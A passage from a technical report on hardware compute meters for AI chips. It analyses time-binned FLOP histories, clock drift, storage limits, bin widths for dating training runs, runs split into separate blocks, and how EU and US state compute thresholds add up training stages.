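O'Gara and colleagues mention that a meter without a capacitor could also round the count up whenever the chip starts. If the meter added an hour of peak-speed computing, 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP, the operator would gain nothing by cutting the power. But this would also inflate the counts of honest operators. A hundred restarts a year would add 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP to the fleet's count, more than a third of the EU threshold. A binned history offers a gentler solution, because the chip can mark the interrupted bin as incomplete and the verifier can work out the most it could have contained.

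An operator might also cut the power while the chip is writing the copy, to corrupt it. The usual defence is to write each copy to a new place and mark it valid only when it is complete, so the previous copy survives.

### Flash wear

Flash memory wears out because the chip must erase a block of cells before rewriting it, and each erasure does a little damage. Endurance varies widely between types of flash, so the calculations below assume 10,000 erasures. If the meter overwrote the same block every hour, the block would reach that limit in about 417 days.

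A ring buffer spreads the wear, since the chip returns to a given block only once per retention period. The number of erasures over the chip's life is therefore

erasures per block = service life / retention period

Over five years, a ring that holds at least 4.4 hours of history writes each block fewer than 10,000 times, and a ring that holds all five years writes each block only once. The bin width does not affect this count if the chip collects bins in SRAM until it can fill a block. Writing every one-second bin to flash immediately might lose less data in a power cut, but some kinds of flash would have to rewrite a whole page each time.

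The software that runs on security chips does not always take this precaution. Kiszka (2025), an engineer at Siemens, warned Linux developers about TPMs that run as firmware and follow a widely copied reference program. If commands keep arriving, the program saves the time to permanent memory about every four seconds. Linux requests random numbers from the TPM once a minute, which by itself causes about 2 million writes a year. If all of those writes went to the same block, it would reach 10,000 erasures in less than two days. Another developer replied that the reference program is designed for memory that does not wear out, and that a physical TPM can postpone its writes. Kiszka had not seen a real TPM fail in this way.

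Heat may shorten these lifetimes. The Trusted Computing Group profile lists operating temperature as one factor in endurance, and an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. A designer would have to test the flash at the temperature it will reach beside the accelerator.

### What the clock has to do

The recorded time of a bin is only as accurate as the clock that determines when the bin closes. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) include accurate timekeeping among the design goals for their whole system, which consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. They add that the processor itself should ideally have access to a reliable real-time clock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that corrects itself for temperature and pressure. They leave open how to stop an operator from speeding it up or slowing it down, for example by heating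 the chip or interfering with its power supply.

Even without interference, clocks drift. A chip clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, 10.5 minutes a year and 53 minutes in five years. By then, the bin labelled 14:00 to 15:00 would cover 13:07 to 14:07. That error hardly matters for daily bins, but it makes the labels on hourly bins wrong. One-second bins would be off by a second after 14 hours, so the verifier could not line up two chips' histories second by second without frequent corrections.

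Clock drift doesn't change the total, because it only moves work from one bin to its neighbour. If each signed reading includes the chip's time, the verifier can also correct the bins' dates later by comparing that time with its own clock. For example, if the chip's clock has gained ten minutes at a steady rate since last year's reading, a bin from the middle of the year is about five minutes off.

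An operator might slow the chip's clock to make a long run look short. A chip that trained for 60 days with its clock at half speed would record 30 days, each with twice the normal amount of computing. The example chip would record 6.9×10¹⁹ FLOP a day, which is high but below the physical maximum of 8.6×10¹⁹. A verifier could not detect this from the bins alone, but at the next reading the chip's clock would be 30 days behind the verifier's.

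### When the clock stops

Many chips have no battery, so their clocks stop when the power goes off. A TPM counts the milliseconds it has been powered and the number of times it has reset or restarted (tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*). The history misses no work while a chip is off, because the chip does no computing then, but every later bin is dated too early.

If a chip is off twice between readings, a verifier can date only some of its daily bins. For example, if 30 days pass on the verifier's clock but only 24 on the chip's, the chip was off for six days in total. Suppose the chip recorded one restart after 10 days of its own time and another after 17. The verifier can date the first ten bins by counting forward from the earlier reading, and the last seven by counting back from the later one. The seven bins in the middle began between day 10 and day 16 on the verifier's clock, but the record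 doesn't show exactly when.

A sudden power cut may also make the clock resume from an old saved value and repeat times it has already reported. The TPM reference code hosted by Android marks the clock as "not safe" if the chip did not shut down properly. In a copy hosted by Linaro, a software engineering organisation, a user can set the clock forward but never back, and the clock becomes "safe" again after a save to permanent memory. On a compute meter, moving the clock forward would have to require the verifier's signature too, since an operator could otherwise date March's work to April.

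A battery avoids most of this. O'Gara and colleagues propose putting one inside the chip's enclosure to cover restarts, shipping and time on the shelf. One of the British specifications required a meter's clock to survive 20 days without power. An AI chip might spend months in a warehouse, so it would need a battery that lasts longer, or the verifier would have to set its date again at installation.

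A worse problem occurs if the clock stops while the chip keeps computing. No tick arrives to close the current bin, so all further work is added to it and, as with a lifetime total, the verifier can't tell when that work was done. A 22-bit hourly bin would overflow after 2.9 hours of training, so it should stay at its maximum instead of wrapping to zero. The verifier can then see that something went wrong, and the separate running total still contains the full amount.

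### Bins that widen with age

A verifier may want to know the hour in which last week's work took place but need only the month for work from three years ago. The chip can save memory by merging old bins instead of deleting them. One layout for five years is:

| Age of the work | Bin width | Number of bins |
|---|---|---:|
| Up to one week | Hour | 168 |
| One week to one year | Day | 358 |
| One to five years | Month | 48 |

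The total is 574 bins, or about 4.6 kB, compared with 350 kB for hourly bins throughout. This layout would fit in the small protected memory that the TPM profile requires, if nothing else needed the space. At the end of each day, the chip adds up the 24 oldest hourly bins and stores the sum as one daily bin. At the end of each month, it combines the oldest month of daily bins into one monthly bin in the same way. A designer would provide about 600 slots, so that a few spares can hold bins until they are merged.

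Merging bins keeps every FLOP in the count but permanently discards detail, so the verifier has to read the bins before they merge. A verifier who reads the chip weekly gets every hourly bin, while one who comes once a quarter gets hourly bins only for the last week and daily bins for the rest. If a dispute with the operator delays the visit by more than a year, some of the daily detail will be lost too. The verifier can keep the data it has already collected, so the chip only needs to store the history since the last visit.

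### Exponential histograms

*Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* (Datar, Gionis and colleagues, 2002) shows how little memory a widening history needs if its answers may be approximate. It considers a device that receives a long stream of 1s and 0s and must report, at any moment, how many of the last N bits were 1s. In a compute meter, each 1 could stand for 10¹² FLOP, and N could be the number of clock ticks in the last five years.

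An exact answer takes about N bits of memory. A single counter fails because it keeps no record of how much old work to subtract as that work passes out of the window. Bins of equal width can also give bad answers. If a chip did nearly all its work in one month, and the window begins in the middle of that month's bin, the device can only estimate how much of the work falls inside the window.

Datar and colleagues solved this with a structure called an exponential histogram, which keeps its entries, called buckets, in time order. Each bucket records a count of units, always a power of two, and the time of the most recent unit. A new unit starts as a bucket of size 1. When there are too many buckets of one size, the device merges the two oldest into a bucket twice as large, which may in turn require a merge of larger buckets.

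If the device allows at most two buckets of each size, the first two units give buckets of 1 and 1. The third triggers a merge, leaving 2 and 1. After five units the buckets are 2, 2 and 1. The seventh unit triggers two merges in a row, leaving 4, 2 and 1. Older work therefore ends up in larger buckets than recent work.

To estimate the work in a window, the device adds up all the buckets that end inside it and subtracts half of the oldest, since that bucket may straddle the window's edge. The error is at most half of that bucket. The merging rule keeps enough smaller, newer buckets to ensure that this is only a small fraction of the total. For a relative error of at most ε, let k be 1/ε, rounded up to an even number. If each tick can bring up to R units, the number of buckets is at most

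(k/2 + 1) · (log₂(2NR/k + 1) + 1)

and each needs about log₂N + log₂(log₂N + log₂R) bits. With one-second ticks over five years, N is 1.58×10⁸ and R is 1,000. An error of 10 per cent then requires at most 215 buckets of 34 bits, or 0.9 kB in total. For 1 per cent, the figure is 7.1 kB. The exact per-second history takes 1.26 GB.

Datar and colleagues also proved that no other method, even a randomized one, can use substantially less memory. *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows* (2016) describes their algorithm as space-optimal, and *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation* (2025) builds on it. *Flattened Exponential Histogram for Sliding Window Queries over Data Streams* (2019) points out that a device with fixed memory has to reserve space for the largest possible count, and most of that space usually stays empty. This waste is tolerable for a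 meter that needs only a few kilobytes.

The guarantee covers only windows that end at the present, such as the last 90 days. To measure a run from 1 to 30 March, a verifier who reads the meter on 1 December has to subtract the estimate for the last 245 days from the estimate for the last 275. If the chip trained throughout, the 10 per cent guarantee allows an error of up to 52 days' work when the true figure is 30 days' work. A 1 per cent guarantee still allows an error of up to about 5 days' work.

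A bucket's width also depends on how much the chip has computed since the work it records. An operator could blur the dates of a secret run by running pointless calculations afterward, which would push the older work into larger buckets. Calendar bins are safer in this respect because their edges stay fixed however much the chip computes, and each complete bin contains an exact count.

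## How wide can a time bin be and still date the compute of a training run?

A calendar bin gives an exact count of the computing a chip did between two fixed times, but a training run may start and stop at any hour. However long the run lasts, only the first and last bins are uncertain. Suppose a developer declares a run from 18:00 on 1 March to 18:00 on 30 March, and the chips keep daily bins. The bins for 2 to 29 March lie wholly inside the declared window and add no error. The bins for 1 and 30 March lie partly outside it, and the record doesn't show how much of the counted work the chips did before the run began or after it ended.

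### Bounds on an edge bin

The chip's peak speed limits how the work in an edge bin can divide. Let the bin have width w and hold b FLOP, let it overlap the run window for a time o, and let p be the chip's peak rate. During the overlap the chip can do at most o·p. During the rest of the bin it can do at most (w − o)·p, so any work beyond that amount must fall inside the window. The computing x that belongs to the window therefore satisfies

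max(0, b − (w − o)·p) ≤ x ≤ min(b, o·p)

If one chip from the example fleet trains at its sustained rate before, during and after the declared window, each daily bin holds 3.46×10¹⁹ FLOP. On 1 March the window covers six hours, in which the chip could do at most 2.16×10¹⁹ FLOP. It could have done the whole day's compute in the other 18 hours, so the lower bound on compute inside the window is zero. On 30 March the chip could do at most 2.16×10¹⁹ FLOP in the six hours after the window, so it must have done at least 1.30×10¹⁹ inside it.

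| Bins | Hours inside the window | Least (10¹⁹ FLOP) | Most (10¹⁹ FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 March | 6 | 0 | 2.16 |
| 2 to 29 March | 672 | 96.77 | 96.77 |
| 30 March | 18 | 1.30 | 3.46 |
| Total | 696 | 98.06 | 102.38 |

With daily bins, the total computing by all 10,000 chips in the window could be anywhere from 9.81×10²⁴ to 1.024×10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is 1.002×10²⁵. The range includes the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so daily bins can't show whether the fleet passed it. Hourly bins would give the true figure exactly, because the window begins and ends on the hour. If it began and ended at half past, they would give a range of 1.001×10²⁵ to 1.004×10²⁵, which is entirely above the threshold.

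A developer who wants to show that a run stayed below a threshold needs the upper bound, while a regulator who wants to prove a breach needs the lower one. A cooperative developer can remove the gap between the bounds by starting and stopping the run at midnight, or by asking for an extra signed reading at each end of the run. Neither method helps a verifier who learns of a run months later.

### The 2w/D rule

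A simple rule gives the size of the edge error in advance. If a chip works at a steady rate r, each edge bin holds r·w. At worst all of it is in doubt, so the two edge bins together leave 2·r·w uncertain. A run of length D uses r·D. The doubtful share, meaning the gap between the upper and lower bounds divided by the true amount, is therefore at most

2·r·w / (r·D) = 2w/D

The rate cancels out, and so does the number of chips.

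| Bin width | 7-day run | 29-day run | 90-day run | Shortest run with at most 5% in doubt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hour | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.7 days |
| Day | 29% | 7% | 2.2% | 40 days |
| Week | 200% | 48% | 16% | 280 days |
| 30 days | 857% | 207% | 67% | 3.3 years |

These figures are maximums, because for a chip at 40 per cent of peak, an edge bin is wholly in doubt only when 40 to 60 per cent of the bin overlaps the window. Averaged over all possible starting times, the doubtful share is 1.2w/D, or about 4 per cent for the 29-day run with daily bins.

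With very wide bins, the result depends heavily on where the run falls relative to the bin edges. If a 29-day run fits inside a single 30-day bin, only one day of the bin is outside the run, and the uncertainty in the run's compute is 9 per cent. If the same run is split evenly between two bins, the bounds range from zero to more than twice the true amount.

The rule also assumes that the chip worked equally hard on both sides of each edge. If heavier work ran just before or after the run, the edge bins hold more compute. The amount in doubt in each edge bin can't exceed what the chip could do at peak speed in the shorter of the bin's two parts, which is at most half the bin. The two edges together therefore leave at most w·p in doubt, or (p/r)·(w/D) as a share of the run. That is 2.5w/D for a run at 40 per cent of peak and 12.5w/D for one at 8 per cent.

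### How long training runs last

The research group Epoch AI has published training times for notable models, including six that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The largest used about 32 times as much compute as the smallest, yet all six trained for between 89 and 104 days. For runs of that length, daily bins leave at most 2.2 per cent of the compute in doubt, and weekly bins leave 13 to 16 per cent. Bins of 30 days leave 58 to 67 per cent in doubt, which is too much for most purposes.

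The newest of the six, Grok 3, dates from February 2025, and runs have been getting longer. In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about 8.6 months (the central estimate, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2) make little economic sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

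The limit comes from a disputed theoretical model. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. It nevertheless finds that the lengths of past runs fit all but the shortest of the model's upper bounds, and its author still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly. If frontier runs lengthen to 8.6 months, weekly bins will leave only about 5 per cent of a run's compute in doubt.

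A designer can't rely on that, because an operator with more chips can finish sooner. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a language model within 30 days on tens of thousands of accelerators. With 100,000 of our example chips, a run would reach the EU threshold in 2.9 days. Daily bins would then leave up to 69 per cent of the run's compute in doubt, and hourly bins up to 3 per cent. As the largest fleets get faster, dating a run of a given size will require narrower bins.

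Stages of training can also be much shorter than the whole run. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model far below the legal thresholds, gives the length and compute of each stage. The table adds the maximum doubt under the 2w/D rule.

| Stage | Length | Share of total FLOP | In doubt with daily bins | In doubt with hourly bins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-training | 23 days | 96.9% | 9% | 0.4% |
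| Long-context training | 20 hours | 0.5% | 240% | 10% |
| Mid-training | 7 days | 1.9% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Post-training | 10 days | 0.6% | 20% | 0.8% |

The mid-training stage ran at only 8 per cent of peak, so heavier work just before or after it could raise the uncertainty in its compute to 179 per cent with daily bins, or 7 per cent with hourly ones. This hardly matters for a cumulative threshold, because the three later stages made up about 3 per cent of the total. When one stage directly follows another on the same chips, all the work in their shared bin counts towards the model anyway. But a verifier checking a declaration stage by stage needs hourly bins. Stages with gaps between them raise further problems, which the next section covers.

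Some models may have no run window. Erben and colleagues describe continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating a model and compute accumulates without a clear start or end. A verifier could still measure the compute used between any two dates, but someone would first have to choose the dates.

### Searching for a run with unknown dates

If nobody has declared a run, the verifier can look for the busiest period of a given length. Using the running total at each bin edge, it can find the busiest m consecutive bins with one subtraction per possible starting bin, so five years of hourly bins require fewer than 44,000 subtractions.

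An undeclared run needn't have started at the edge of a bin. A window of length m·w can overlap as many as m + 1 bins. If A(m) is the largest total in any m consecutive bins, the most computing M that the chips did in any window of that length satisfies

A(m) ≤ M ≤ A(m + 1)

For steady work, the two bounds differ by one bin rather than two, because shifting a window of fixed length removes as much time at one end as it adds at the other. The total for the busiest 28 days is therefore uncertain by 3.6 per cent (1/28) with daily bins and by 25 per cent with weekly bins.

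Suppose the example fleet spends a year on light work at a tenth of its sustained rate, except for 30 days at the full rate. Its total for the year is 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP. If it had done light work all year, the total would have been 1.26×10²⁵, which is also above the EU threshold. The total for the busiest 30 days differs tenfold between the two cases, at 1.04×10²⁵ FLOP with the busy month and 1.04×10²⁴ without it. Daily bins would also date the busy month to within a day at each end.

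If the fleet kept 30-day bins and the busy month fell half in one and half in the next, each bin would hold 5.7×10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier could conclude only that the fleet performed between 5.7×10²⁴ and 1.14×10²⁵ FLOP in its busiest 30 days. Running for 60 days at 55 per cent of the sustained rate would produce the same bin totals.

The verifier must repeat the search for different window lengths. Windows shorter than about 12 days can be skipped, because the fleet needs that long to reach 10²⁵ FLOP even at peak speed. Longer windows include more ordinary work, and in this example the light work alone passes the threshold after 289 days. Beyond that length the search is little more useful than a lifetime total, so its usefulness depends on a limit to how long a run can plausibly last. Epoch AI's nine-month estimate is for commercial runs, and an operator who wants to hide a run might accept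 a slower one.

### One history per chip or one for the fleet

The verifier could ask for each chip's bins or only for their sum across the fleet. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider accepting aggregated figures, such as average utilisation and total running time. They note that some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and that submitting every GPU's logs would be unwieldy. Hourly bins are small enough to send in full, but matching the histories of failed chips with those of their replacements would take some effort.

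A fleet's total doesn't show which chips did the work. If 3,000 of the 10,000 example chips carry out a declared run for 90 days and the others answer users' questions at the same rate, the fleet's total for the window is 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP. The 3,000 chips account for 9.3×10²⁴ of that, which is below the EU threshold. To rely on the smaller number, the verifier needs a reason to believe that the other 7,000 took no part in the run.

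Scher and Thiergart describe one way to justify leaving chips out of the sum. An operator could divide chips into small groups, of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can still serve text queries, but it can't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. With a history for each chip, the verifier can exclude the whole group, whatever it was computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that better distributed training methods could weaken this argument.

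The sum also doesn't distinguish more chips from busier ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes pre-training that ran for about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then for 35 days on 1,024. Separate histories would show that the activity of the 512 added GPUs changed on the tenth day. If only the sum were available, its rise that day could also be explained by the original 512 working twice as fast. If the added GPUs had been running experiments until then, the sum might not change at all, and the verifier would count those experiments as part of the run.

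Separate histories also make faulty or falsified meters easier to find. A chip that records zero while its neighbours record a month of heavy training stands out in its own history, but it lowers the fleet's total by only 0.01 per cent.

### Other work inside the window

Even a perfectly dated count includes all the work the chips did in the window, not just training. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its own data centre's compute for inference (running finished models) and 20 per cent for training, when it is using the whole site to train one model. Over 90 days, 20 per cent of the example fleet's work comes to 6.2×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, while the real run uses 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips work at the same rate in both cases, their bins hold the same numbers, so the developer's claim can't be checked at any bin width.

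Honest developers also do a lot of work besides final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research and development compute spending that went into the final runs of released models. It was 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending. If the other work ran at half the efficiency, OpenAI's 9.6 per cent of spending would become about 17.5 per cent of FLOP.

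A run window excludes experiments from other months, but some experiments take place in the middle of training. When the Olmo 3 developers fine-tuned their model on example answers, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The learning rate sets how strongly each batch of data changes the weights. Earlier, they had trained two versions in parallel on 512 GPUs each and merged them. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving discarded branches out of a model's cumulative compute but counting the work on each version that is merged. Under this rule, whether the work counts depends on what the developer later did with the results, which the meter doesn't record.

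Developers differ in what they count as the compute of a training run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the stages that led to the released model. This total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the use of a model to translate data. For one stage, however, the paper reports all the time the cluster was reserved, including start-up and recovery from failures. A meter would count the arithmetic in the omitted work but not the time the chips spent idle. A mismatch between bins and a declaration therefore needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a sign of cheating.

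Repeated computation creates a gap between the declared compute and the compute performed, even when the chips only train the declared model. In each training step, a network processes the data in a forward pass, then calculates how to adjust its weights in a backward pass. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard some of them and calculate them again when needed. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP whose chips performed 1.5×10²⁵.

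Such a gap arises when chips repeat operations that the usual formula for training compute counts only once. For a model with N active parameters and D tokens (pieces of text) of training data, the forward passes take about 2ND operations and the backward passes 4ND, so the formula gives 6ND. Repeating every forward pass once adds another 2ND, which brings the total to 8ND, a third more than the formula gives. A 50 per cent excess would require further repetition, for example of steps lost in a crash. Either excess is far larger than the 7 per cent uncertainty from using daily bins for a 29-day run. Regulators would have to decide whether repeated operations count towards a threshold.

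The dated total is only an upper bound on the run's compute. As with a lifetime total, the operator can lower it by proving that some of the computing was other work. Repeated computation makes that harder because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, an operator could exploit the gap between declared and actual operations. If the verifier accepted that a permitted job declared at 10²⁵ FLOP had needed 1.5×10²⁵, when it had needed only 1.33×10²⁵, the operator could hide 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP of other work. The verifier could narrow the gap by repeating a sample of the job's steps on a metered chip to count the operations per step. It could then multiply that count by the number of steps and compare the result with the bins.

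## Can the records reveal one training run spread over separate periods?

A developer can pause a training run at almost any moment and resume it later. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and of the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust them. At about 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes. To resume, the chips load the checkpoint and continue from the step where they stopped. Loading takes time but hardly any arithmetic, so a compute meter barely registers it.

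Some gaps in training are short. When a chip fails, the others may sit idle until engineers have replaced it, and then repeat the steps since the last checkpoint. A company may also use the chips for a more urgent project for a few days. The longest gaps usually fall between stages of training. After pre-training, a developer might wait weeks before fine-tuning the model on example answers, or before starting reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. A year later, the developer might train the same weights further for a new version.

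These later stages can take a large share of the compute. They took about 3 per cent in the EngGPT2 example, but Erben and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 20 per cent of their compute for post-training. If pre-training takes 8.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and later stages make up 20 per cent of the total, the total is 1.06×10²⁵ FLOP and the model exceeds the threshold.

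### How the law adds up separate stages

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run and include any further development by the provider, even after the model has gone on sale. Providers should estimate the model's total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, they should keep monitoring compute throughout the lifecycle, in case a later stage takes the model over the threshold.

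If the number of chips changes during a run, the guidelines let the provider estimate the compute of each period separately and add up the results. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent. At the threshold, a 30 per cent error is 3×10²⁴ FLOP, or almost nine days of training on the example fleet.

Under the EU guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a model writes 100 samples of private training data and the developer keeps only the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Evaluations don't count, nor does exploratory research that only teaches the developer's staff something. The guidelines also exclude recomputing intermediate results to save memory, so this repeated work doesn't count towards the threshold, but a meter would still include it.

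The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It also says that a different company that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The legal result can therefore depend on who carried out a later stage, which a meter doesn't record.

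California's SB 53 adds the compute of the original training run to that of "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (codified text published by Counsel Stack). New York's definition uses the same words, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes Illinois's count the same way. All three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

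Neither the state definitions nor the EU guidelines limit how much time may pass between two stages. A verifier might therefore need several years of records to check a model's total compute.

### Three blocks in six months

Suppose the example fleet does a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in three blocks over 180 days. In each block, all 10,000 chips train for 9.6 days at 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, performing 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP in total. The rest of the time, they answer users' questions at an average of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip.

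The fleet's meters advance by 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP in the 180 days. They would have advanced by 1.6×10²⁵ if the fleet had only run inference. Both totals are above the EU threshold, so crossing it doesn't show that the fleet did any training. The higher total doesn't show this either, because a fleet that did 48 per cent more inference and no training would record the same amount.

Looking for the busiest 30 days doesn't reveal the run either, although it worked for the single busy month in the earlier example. If the gaps between blocks last at least 20 days, no 30-day window contains more than ten days of training, so the busiest window holds about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold.

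Daily bins show much more, and a graph of them would have three clear plateaus. On an ordinary day the fleet records 8.6×10²² FLOP. During each block it records 3.5×10²³ FLOP a day, four times as much, for nine days, followed by a tenth day that mixes training and inference. The 30 busy days add up to 1.01×10²⁵ FLOP, including the few hours of inference on the last day of each block.

Bins of 30 days obscure this pattern. If the blocks start on days 26, 86 and 146, each is split roughly evenly between two bins. All six bins then hold between 3.8×10²⁴ and 3.9×10²⁴ FLOP, which looks like six months of steady work. If each block fell within a single bin, three bins would hold 5.1×10²⁴ FLOP and the others 2.6×10²⁴. The verifier would know that the fleet had been busier in three of the months, but not whether the extra work took ten days or thirty.

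A block is guaranteed to contain at least one whole bin only if the bins are at most half as long as the block. For a 9.6-day block the limit is 4.8 days, so daily bins are short enough, but weekly bins may not be.

### Why no bin width can link two periods

The three plateaus together breach the threshold only if the chips were training the same model in each. A second fleet could train three unrelated models on the same dates, each from new random weights and each using 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. If its chips worked at the same rate as the first fleet's at every moment, r(t) would be identical, and so would every total, reading and bin calculated from it.

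Narrower bins, even a microsecond wide, can't help. The two fleets differ in which weights the chips loaded at the start of the second and third blocks, and a count of operations contains no information about that. Petrie and Aarne point out the same weakness in accounting that relies on developers' descriptions of their work, because a developer could describe the parts of one large run as several unrelated runs.

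The same limit applies to a single plateau. A month of uninterrupted heavy work might be one model or two trained back to back.

The bins do narrow down what the verifier has to find out. Three plateaus can be divided among models in five ways: all three separate, any of three pairs together, or all three together. Two plateaus contain only 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP, so the training crosses the threshold only if all three belong to one model. If the verifier accepts that the work between the plateaus was inference, the operator can show that no model crossed the threshold by proving that any one plateau came from training a different model from the other two.

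The verifier can therefore ask the operator where the weights at the start of each plateau came from, and focus its checks on 30 days of work instead of 180. It can still use the kind of compute accounting Scher and Thiergart describe. Shavit's weight snapshots could also help, because comparing copies from the end of one block and the start of the next would show whether training continued from the same weights.

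Some useful evidence comes from outside the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and the staff who restarted a run would know what they had loaded. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. If a model declared at 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP performed like others trained with 10²⁵, the verifier would have a reason to look at the earlier plateaus, although a better algorithm or better data could also explain the performance.

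### How a longer horizon causes false alarms

A verifier looking for divided runs must choose a horizon, the longest time it will allow between the start of a run's first block and the end of its last. The compute recorded in the busiest period of that length is an upper bound on the compute used by any run that fits within the horizon. The table compares the fleet that trained in three blocks with one that only answered questions.

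| Horizon | Busiest period, three blocks and inference (10²⁵ FLOP) | Busiest period, inference only (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 60 days | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 90 days | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 130 days | 1.87 | 1.12 |
| 180 days | 2.31 | 1.56 |

The three-block run lasts 130 days from beginning to end. With a horizon that long, an alarm set at 10²⁵ FLOP would go off for both fleets, because inference alone reaches the threshold after 116 days. With a 90-day horizon, it would go off only for the fleet that trained, but the busiest 90 days contain just two of the three blocks, and inference supplies nearly half of the total.

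If a fleet's ordinary work averages r FLOP a day and the threshold is H, false alarms begin at a horizon of H/r days. That is 12 days for 100,000 chips doing the same inference, and 3.2 years for the original 10,000 chips under the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. A simple alarm on total compute might be practical for a small fleet under a high threshold, but it would go off constantly for the largest operators.

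The verifier could instead add up the compute from only those days on which the fleet did more than, say, 2×10²³ FLOP. At a horizon of 130 days or more, the total would be 1.01×10²⁵ FLOP for the three-block fleet. For the inference-only fleet, it would be zero at any horizon. But this total is no longer an upper bound on training compute, since it leaves out any training done on days below that threshold. The verifier can use it to decide where to look, but can't rule out a large training run because the total is low.

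It would also flag developers who train often. If a developer trains a new model with 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP every 60 days, the fleet's records show three plateaus after six months, which make one possible set of three. After a year there are six plateaus and 20 possible sets of three, each with enough total compute for a run above the threshold. The operator would have to explain all six plateaus, even though no model came near the threshold.

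### The history has to cover the horizon

Suppose the chips keep daily bins for only 90 days, and the verifier first reads them on day 180. By then, the history no longer includes the first block or the first five days of the second. The remaining bins show 14.3 days of training, totaling 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP, and nothing in them suggests a run above the threshold.

The lifetime total still includes the missing work. If the verifier also had a reading from day 0, it could calculate that the fleet performed 1.16×10²⁵ FLOP in the first 90 days. But it couldn't tell whether the fleet did a mixture of training and inference or only inference at about one and a half times the usual rate.

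A visit on day 90 would have preserved every bin. The chip's history and the verifier's archive together have to cover the horizon, so a verifier who visits rarely needs the chip to keep its history for longer. If the chip merges old bins into wider ones, it also has to keep the daily detail that long, because a ten-day plateau is hard to recognise in a monthly bin.

Five years of daily bins take up only 15 kB per chip, so false alarms will usually limit the horizon before storage does.

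### How FLOP receipts would link the periods

To link separate periods, the record has to follow the weights from one to the next. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this with the receipts mentioned earlier. Their design uses an interlock, which is a guarantee processor placed on the chip's connection to the outside. Each interlock keeps a log of every source of computing that could have influenced the data now on its chip. The procedure has four steps:

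1. Before a job starts, the operator turns each chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again. No results from earlier work remain.
2. The interlock generates a new identity number for the session and sets that session's FLOP count to zero. The count then rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
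4. The receiving interlock reads the log and adds any sources it hasn't seen before. If a source is already in its own log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The compute behind a result is the sum of all the counts in the log. If Lᵢ(s) is the count that chip i holds for source s, and a message arrives from chip j, the update is

Lᵢ(s) ← max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s)) for every source s

and the total behind chip i's data is

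F = Σₛ Lᵢ(s)

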